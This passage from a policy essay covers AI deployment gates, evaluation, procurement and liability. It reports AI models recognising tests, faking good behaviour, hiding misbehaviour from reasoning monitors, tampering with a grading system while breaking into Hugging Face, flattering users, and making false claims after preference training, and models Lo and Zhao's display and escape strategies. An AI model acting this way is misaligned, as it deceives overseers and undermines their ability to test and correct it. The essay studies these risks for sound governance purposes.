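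Compute controls help little after that, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single server with eight H200s, which reaches only about 1% of the November rule's threshold for remote access. Chip restrictions could still limit how many copies one person runs, but a hobbyist or a criminal may need only one copy.

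American export law has also moved away from controlling weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of the largest closed models, and the November rule removed it. That category exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped a developer from releasing a model publicly. A government that wants to control the copying of an open-weight model has to act before the weights are public.

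## Deciding which models may be deployed and which ones spread

To stop a dangerous model before its release, a government needs to know how the model behaves. Tests can provide some of that knowledge, but they can prevent a release only if somebody has the power to block a model that fails.

### Who tests models, and what a failed test can stop

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their staff check, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, and managers then decide whether to release it, add safeguards or limit who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks unaided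 at a comparable level. Removing that model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Anthropic's decision gave defenders some time to prepare, but one company cannot stop an ability from spreading by withholding its own model if its rivals release models with the same ability.

Governments also test models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. It cannot forbid a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has relied on voluntary agreements with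 developers. NIST judged Zhipu's model the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far, but by then the weights were public and the release could no longer be blocked.

Few laws make a developer get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to order a model's withdrawal, but only after the model is on the market. China comes closer to licensing. Since 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and much of the assessment concerns political content. A model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways, because an approval requirement screens out only the dangers it tests for. Laws more often require approval for particular uses of AI. American law requires it for much of the software that diagnoses disease, and California requires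 permits for driverless cars.

A law that required approval for every frontier model would need many more testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and rising compute costs were straining evaluators, just as models were becoming harder to measure. Testing can also cause harm. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Lo and Zhao report that about 1,200 agents took part in the test and about 700 of them in the intrusion, and that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had not released the models. A regulator would also need rules about the conditions in which companies test models this capable.

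### A permit that California could narrow

A government can keep control of an AI system after approving it, as California has done with Waymo, whose driverless cars carry paying passengers. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

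MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the order applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and carrying passengers. Waymo therefore cannot test a fix on those freeways in an empty car.

The order took Waymo's software off freeways in California before Waymo had changed it, and also gave Waymo a reason to improve it. But Waymo went further than the DMV required. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and stopped them everywhere. The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas. Waymo may have expected regulators there to follow California, or it may have agreed that the cars were not ready.

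The DMV had advantages that a regulator of general-purpose models would lack. Driving is a single task, and it takes place in public, where police and other drivers notice mistakes. People use language models for thousands of tasks, mostly in private. A regulator could still issue a similar order, for instance one that bars a model from controlling power stations but lets people use it to write emails. That would work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

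### How strict should a gate be?

Lo and Zhao show why imposing the harshest possible penalty on AI systems that fail a safety evaluation can backfire. Their model follows four types of AI system that differ in how they respond to human control, and each type passes its behaviour on to its successors. Evaluators try to identify systems that put their own spread ahead of benefiting people. A system judged to be doing this fails the evaluation and loses a share π, called the replication penalty, of the copies it would otherwise have had in the next generation. The penalty is 1 if failure means a complete ban, and it might be 0.3 if failure means a limit on the number of customers. The evaluators make mistakes at a rate ε, both by failing good systems and by passing bad ones.

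| Type | Behaviour | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts all its resources into its own spread | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Spends a share c of its resources on benefiting people | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Behaves like the self-directed type but spends c_D on passing the evaluation | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Spends c_E on spreading through channels that people do not control | 1 − c_E |

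A growth of 1 is what a self-directed system would achieve if nobody restricted it. The compliant type grows fastest only if

c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

where min(c_D, c_E) is the cost of the cheaper form of evasion. The lower bound exists because compliance is costly, so self-directed systems outgrow compliant ones unless the penalty costs them more. The upper bound exists because evaluators sometimes fail a compliant system by mistake. Display and escape avoid that risk, and avoiding it is worth more when the penalty is heavier.

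In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance uses 10% of a system's resources, display 15% and escape 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Compliance then wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

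A complete ban on every system that fails would therefore favour systems that fake good behaviour. But if the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the lower bound becomes about 0.110 and the upper bound about 1.11. No penalty can exceed 1, so compliance would then win under any penalty above about 0.110, including a complete ban. The ban starts to favour faking good behaviour once the error rate passes about 5.6%, so a regulator who wants to use strict gates should first spend money on better tests.

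Lo and Zhao use one error rate for both failing compliant systems and passing self-directed ones, but the upper bound depends only on how often evaluators fail compliant systems. If evaluators failed 2% of compliant systems and passed 18% of self-directed ones, a complete ban would still favour compliance, even though the two rates average 10%. So a regulator that makes a test harsher to catch more self-directed systems may encourage evasion if the test also fails more compliant ones. Letting developers appeal or retake the test would help, provided that this did not also let more display systems through.

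Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, claim that attempts to control evolving AI will select for ways around the control "unless 100% efficient", much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In Lo and Zhao's model the control doesn't have to be perfect, because evasion has a cost that exceeds its benefit when the penalty is between the two bounds. But the model keeps that cost, c_D, fixed. It will fall if systems that can fake good behaviour at a lower cost displace the others. With an error rate of 10%, a fall in c_D from 0.15 to 0.12 would lower the upper bound from 0.556 to 0.222. Below about 0.111, no penalty would favour compliance. The claim could therefore be right in the long run if the tests do not improve as well.

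Selection between deployed systems would take a long time to produce this outcome. If display systems started as 1% of an otherwise compliant population and the penalty were 0.9, they would need about 124 generations to make up half of it. Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so this would take at least 31 years. Training inside a company can have the same effect much sooner, because it adjusts a model thousands of times towards whatever scores well. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

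Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the costs they depend on. Their model also leaves out developers, who could respond to a failed test by fixing the system. A heavy penalty might give developers a strong reason to do so, but it would also give them a reason to train the system just to pass the test, which is often cheaper than fixing it.

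### When a model recognises a test

A system that can tell when it is being tested can easily display good behavior, because it has to behave well only during tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for it in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from prompts that resembled real use. The probes could do this, and they also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. This suggests that the model represents these tests as artificial, but not that this affects its behavior.

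More recent models often recognise tests but rarely mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

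A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was faking. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more direct measure of whether such suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic had investigators examine the internal activity behind each transcript of its behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

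The direction matters because, in the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and testers can learn only from the other trials. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, 40 remain. If it misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it suspects nothing, those 40 trials have only a 33% chance of catching it, whereas 1,000 unsuspected trials would almost certainly catch it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that the problem may also become harder to detect, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested.

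Testers can build tests from records of real use, so that models have fewer cues that they are being tested. They can also suppress the internal activity that represents being tested, repeat the test and compare the results, which would provide the estimate that cheema wants. Another option is to rely more on observation after release, as California did with Waymo. Lo and Zhao assume that display systems cannot fool this later observation. That may be optimistic, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents in use are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

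### What happens when control ends

Suppose that a gate works, and nearly all AI systems behave well when the government abolishes it or loses the ability to enforce it. If people then support all systems equally, good behaviour brings no advantage but still has a cost. In Lo and Zhao's example the cost is 5% a generation. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the number of fully aligned systems for each self-directed one falls to

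0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

of what it was. This sounds like a collapse, but its effect depends on the starting point. If aligned systems outnumbered the others by 99 to 1, they would still make up about 88% of the total after one human generation. After two they would make up about 37%.

Lo and Zhao also simulated three less extreme cases, in which people kept giving aligned systems some advantage after control ended. One human generation later, the aligned share of behaviour was still at least 87% in every case, but it was falling towards 48%, 20% and 38%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. For decades, anyone measuring the systems' behaviour could reasonably conclude that the gate had solved the problem.

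If the gate has removed every self-directed system, the loss is limited because selection can at worst favour the least aligned type that remains. New variation could still bring back something worse. If the gate misses even a few self-directed systems, they can eventually take over.

What lasts, in this model, is a continuing reward for good behaviour. Let s be the chance that people correctly tell whether a system is aligned, and let B be the extra resources that they give to systems they believe are aligned, as a fraction of a system's normal earnings. Selection favours full alignment if

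(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Suppose a government contract adds 15% to a model's revenue and good behaviour costs 10% of revenue. The government then has to judge models correctly at least five times in six for the contract to offset that cost. If it does no better than a coin toss, even an enormous contract has no effect, because bad models win it as often as good ones.

People could also reward alignment by choosing which systems to rescue after a failure that hits many copies at once, such as a fault in shared weights. But without other rewards, this supports little alignment if such failures are rare. If they occur in 2% of generations and alignment puts a system at a 10% disadvantage, the aligned share cannot exceed 2/10, or 20%, however well people choose. Lo and Zhao add that judging systems takes effort but benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave it to others. This is an argument for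 publicly funding evaluation.

### What rankings, ratings and audiences reward

Leaderboards and user ratings already reward some permitted models over others. On LMArena, a popular leaderboard, users see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The version Meta released came 32nd. Users who chose Maverick from the ranking before the correction would have got a different version from the one voters had liked.

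Ratings can also change the models themselves. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The update had done well in user trials. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal, and it concluded that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. OpenAI was able to reverse the change because the fault was obvious, but a subtler fault might have remained in the model.

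El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of pressure in an experiment. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each item, and another language model, playing 20 people with different biographies, commented on both and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writer on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the comments. Finally, the models wrote about items they had not seen in training, and GPT-4o checked these messages for false claims and other harmful content.

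The table gives the results for the variant with comments. The first column of numbers shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's.

| Task and model | Contests won | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
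| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both models, harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, which made false claims less often as its posts became more popular, so the trade-off between winning and honesty is not inevitable.

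Qwen's false claims on social media rose by 188.6%, but from a low base, to about one post in 21. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method behind the sales gain raised deception by only 5.7%. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but won hardly any more contests. The training itself may have caused part of the harm, regardless of what the audience preferred. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help settle this, just as removing agents at random helped in the simulated market of question-answering agents.

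People, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained model's pitches. When El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions from the sales task, the participants chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Few of the pitches contained false claims, so this does not show that people liked those claims in particular.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not punish a lie. A real customer who was promised silicone and received plastic would find out, and might return the case or leave a bad review. Training the sales agent on purchases alone might reward the silicone claim, but training it on purchases minus returns would discourage it. A rule about when ratings are collected could therefore matter as much as a rule about honesty. A timing rule would help less with campaign statements or news posts, because few readers ever learn whether these are true.

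### Do buyers select for well-behaved AI?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that the market already selects for the right traits, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. Among animals, a mating preference can spread even if it harms those who have it. For example, some women may prefer unfaithful men, and their sons may also be unfaithful and leave many descendants. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. A line of models continues if it pleases paying customers, so selection favours usefulness, along with some flattery.

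Boudry cites a similar argument by Will Rinehart, who finds that AI companies are racing towards better alignment. Rinehart argues that companies under pressure to release new models also need better tools for making them behave. This is plausible for faults that hurt the buyer. Customers will soon stop using an agent that deletes their files, even if no regulator intervenes.

El and Zou's sales agent is a harder case, because it deceives the shop's customers rather than the shop that buys it. The shop would be pleased with an agent that sold more, at least until customers began returning their purchases. Buyers may also ignore risks to themselves that are rare or hard to see. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predicts that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Markets therefore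 probably select for models that obey and satisfy the buyer, which is only part of what most people mean by alignment.

The rising alignment scores that Rinehart relies on are also uncertain evidence, because awareness of being tested has shaped Claude's choices in a growing share of audits. Until developers measure how much of the improvement depends on that awareness, the higher scores could reflect better behaviour, a better show of it during tests, or both.

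Cowen makes one large exception, for military AI. Armed forces want models that can help kill people and that follow orders. Cowen expects selection to make these models extremely obedient, and thinks the danger comes from evil or mistaken people giving the orders. A larger consumer market might then be a useful counterweight. But Boudry counts obedience among the evidence of domestication. A perfectly domesticated model would be dangerous with the wrong owner, and a deployment gate that tested only for obedience would let it through.

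### Governments as buyers

A government can influence which models spread by deciding what it and its contractors may buy, without licensing any models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

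The proposal follows narrower and milder ones. In June 2025 leaders of the House committee on China introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using AI made by foreign adversaries, as Baksh and Friedman reported in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (2025). A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but let buyers decide which to use.

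The chairmen's committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that companies choose Chinese models for their price, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. The price is low partly because state funds support leading Chinese developers, which are making heavy losses. Cost is therefore the main criterion determining which models spread in this market, and another government is paying to keep it low. A purchasing rule would add a second criterion for the part of the market that depends on federal contracts.

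The chairmen want to act early because of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Congress heard warnings about the companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model could be harder to remove, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The bill of materials is meant to deal with this and resembles the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose.

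Like the chip controls, however, the contract ban would select developers by nationality rather than by how careful they are. A Chinese developer would have no reason to make its models safer for the sake of federal contracts, because it could not qualify however safe they were. The chairmen answer that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. If that is true, a buyer could learn something from a model's origin that its test results do not show. The argument is strongest for deliberate sabotage, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model write insecure code, and weaker for ordinary carelessness, which testers can look for in a model from any country.

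A government could use both criteria. It could exclude Chinese models from the most sensitive work, where a hidden fault could do the most damage, and award other contracts partly on the results of tests that any developer could take. American developers would then have to compete on safety too if they wanted federal contracts, even without the threat of a fine. The tests would need to be accurate and hard for models to recognise as tests, or contracts would go to the models best at passing them rather than the safest ones.

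## Making developers pay for the harm their systems cause

Release tests and purchasing rules work only if someone can judge a model before it does harm. Liability applies afterwards, when a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand, and the government does not have to decide which precautions are worth their cost.

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance that a new model will do $20 billion of damage. On average it prevents $200 million of damage. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage will take the precaution, because it costs a quarter of what it saves.

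The law can make developers pay in two main ways. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. American judges sometimes test this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented on average, and a developer that skipped the $50 million precaution would be negligent by that test. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

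The choice between strict liability and negligence matters when some risk remains despite reasonable care. Suppose a carefully built model still has a 0.5% chance of doing $20 billion of damage, and its developer expects to earn $60 million from it. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it does not release the model. Under negligence, it releases the model because it took reasonable care and expects to pay nothing. Strict liability also helps when a court cannot identify which precaution the developer should have taken. That may happen often with AI, because researchers do not fully understand why models misbehave.

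### Firms that cannot pay and victims who cannot sue

A developer with $2 billion in assets cannot lose more than $2 billion, whatever a court awards. A 1% chance of losing that much costs it $20 million on average, so it saves money by skipping the $50 million precaution. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed such "judgment-proof" firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

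A rich developer may skip the precaution too if victims rarely win. If there is only a 20% chance that a court would hold it liable, the precaution saves it $40 million on average. More generally, a developer that cares only about money takes a precaution if

fall in risk × chance of being held liable × the smaller of damage and assets > cost of the precaution

In this example, a developer certain to be held liable saves money by taking the precaution only if it has more than $5 billion in assets, and a rich developer does so only if its chance of being held liable is above 25%. Limited assets and uncertain liability also compound each other. A developer with $10 billion in assets and a 40% chance of being held liable would skip the precaution, but would take it if it had only one of these problems.

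Negligence can be a better rule than strict liability for a firm with limited assets. Suppose a $50 million precaution only halves the risk of an accident, from 2% to 1%, and the firm has $3 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the firm's expected loss from $60 million to $30 million, which saves less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if an accident happens, so it saves the full $60 million. But negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell whether the firm took the precaution.

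The developer with $2 billion also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from an accident from $20 billion to $10 billion, because it would lose everything either way. Firms can make themselves judgment-proof, for instance by putting a risky project in a subsidiary that owns very little. Google could pay $20 billion, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so every developer is judgment-proof against the worst outcomes.

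Other harms are too small or scattered to sue over. If an AI shopping agent overcharges ten million people by $3 each, they lose $30 million in total, but none of them will hire a lawyer to recover $3. They could sue as a group, though many companies' terms of service forbid it. Anyone who does sue has to prove that the system caused the harm, and much of the evidence may be in the developer's records. Several companies may also have helped build the system. If one company sells a hospital an agent that runs on a second company's open-weight model, fine-tuned by a third, each can blame the others.

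### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation better controls a risk. The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI.

| Condition | Favours liability | Favours regulation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Firms know more than the government | The government knows at least as much | Developers know their own models best, but nobody understands the worst risks well |
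| Ability to pay | Firms can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed their assets | Large developers can pay for ordinary accidents, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know whom to sue and can prove their case | The harm is scattered, delayed or hard to trace | Often hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | Inspections are cheap and trials expensive | Both are expensive |

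These conditions support liability for everyday accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and regulation for catastrophes. A government can also use both for the same risk. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that this is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator who does not know how risky each firm is has to set much the same standard for all of them, and liability gives the riskier firms a reason to exceed it.

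Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore argued on the website Lawfare that tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. The law professor Gabriel Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people, and that liability addresses it directly by making developers bear the cost. His argument needs an answer to the judgment-proof problem, because most of the harm that worries him would come from catastrophes.

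### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe, since nobody could collect damages after human extinction. A dangerous system may first cause a smaller accident. An article in Noema describes such a case, in which an AI harms some people and so reveals that its goals differ from its users'. Its owners can then reprogram it or shut it down. A system more aware of its situation might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the injuries that occurred, so Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

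To see how large these might be, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, or $1 billion on average. It also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss. One formula for the award is

punitive damages = e × expected catastrophic harm / chance of a near miss

where e is the percentage by which the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer reduces the risk of near misses by 1%. If the two risks fall together, e is 1 and the award is $10 billion. A developer that reduces its near misses by a tenth then saves $100 million in expected damages, which equals the catastrophic harm it prevents on average.

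If e is lower, the award should be lower too, because a developer can prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely, for example by adding a filter that blocks only the behaviour that led to the last lawsuit. In the discussion of another article on the proposal, Weil concedes that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate near misses without doing much about the risk of catastrophe, and therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to the connection between the two. That would help, but the connection depends on how a developer prevents near misses, which a court can't know in advance. Retraining the model properly might reduce both risks, while the filter reduces only the risk of near misses.

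The court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Experts' estimates can differ a hundredfold, and so could the awards based on them. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that American law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the harm. If the near miss did $5 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 2,000 times that amount. It would also bankrupt the developer with $2 billion, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

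An article from the Institute for Law & AI describes two further limits. Some catastrophes may come without warning, leaving no near miss to punish. A company that advances the frontier may also lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, but a court could not reasonably make that company pay for the accidents its rivals then cause.

### Insurers as gates

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay victims. Professor Weil would combine strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an advertisement for Weil's February talk (Harvard College, 2026).

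Suppose the law requires the developer with $2 billion to insure itself for $20 billion. If an insurer can check whether developers take the $50 million precaution, it will charge a careless one about $200 million, plus its own costs, and a careful one much less. The developer will then take the precaution. But if the insurer cannot check and half of all developers are careful, it will charge everyone about $100 million. Taking the precaution then saves the developer nothing, so it has less reason to be careful than it had when its own $2 billion was at risk.

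Insurance also affects which developers grow. Without it, a careless developer with $2 billion in assets loses an average of $20 million per model, while a careful one spends $50 million on the precaution. Careless developers therefore grow faster on average, so limited assets weaken liability's selection effect as well as its incentive effect.

Even if every developer could pay in full, selection would work slowly, because accidents are so rare that a careless developer could go years without one. An insurance premium that accurately reflects a developer's risk turns the rare cost of an accident into a regular one. It would leave a careless developer about $150 million worse off than a careful one with every model, whether or not an accident happened. But if insurers charged everyone the same, careful developers would pay for the precaution as well as the premium, and careless ones would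 outgrow them.

Where the law requires insurance, an insurer can also keep a developer off the market by refusing to cover it, much as a regulator can by denying it a licence. The insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to inspect carefully, but it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy's limit. A developer might also look for the least demanding insurer, so a government would have to check that insurers could pay claims and were not approving everyone.

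The insurance industry does not yet perform this role for frontier AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, however, audits AI agents and offers insurance for those that meet its safety standard. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires frontier developers in general to insure against catastrophes, so a developer that cannot get cover can still release its models. Insurers also have few past accidents on which to base premiums.

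### The law in December 2026

The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to bring it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company was not at fault, but not for money that the agent loses.

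Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence may often succeed when a model fails in a new way. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially, so some openly shared models may escape both liability and chip-based controls.

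The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026 socialist and green members of the European Parliament demanded a new liability law. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

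Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing debate about who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, but product liability mainly covers products that companies have already supplied. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

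In the United States, people harmed by AI mainly rely on state tort law. Several bills in Congress would add federal rules, but none had passed by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would make developers liable for negligent design and failure to warn, and strictly liable for some defective systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*. Digital Policy Alert says the bill would also target terms of service that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a company's liability. That provision could help the customers who each lost $3, if it let them sue as a group.

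A newer bill responds to attacks by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators liable, under civil and criminal law, when agents hack into computers. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley says the civil part would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that existing hacking laws may be hard to apply because prosecutors sometimes have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would go further than Hawley's test because victims would not have to show that a developer had been reckless.

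Other senators would combine liability with regulation, as Shavell's model recommends. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block dangerous models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could weaken liability if it removed protections that victims now use.

Courts have begun to apply existing law to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to continue a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for some of the claims, so Garcia could argue that its design was defective. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026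 to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others against them. Settlements compensate families without a trial, but they leave other developers unsure how much care a court would require.

### A bankrupt company whose product survived

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, a year after it announced the end of open-ended chats for under-18s. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

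Character.AI's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost it about $10 million a month in 2025, according to figures that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes from Koebler's reporting. The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy, but a company with the same costs would have been in trouble without them. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability removes careless firms.

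The app is likely to keep running after the company is gone. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won its app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Cash makes up $24.7 million of that, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. If a court approves the sales after hearings on December 7 and 8, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer.

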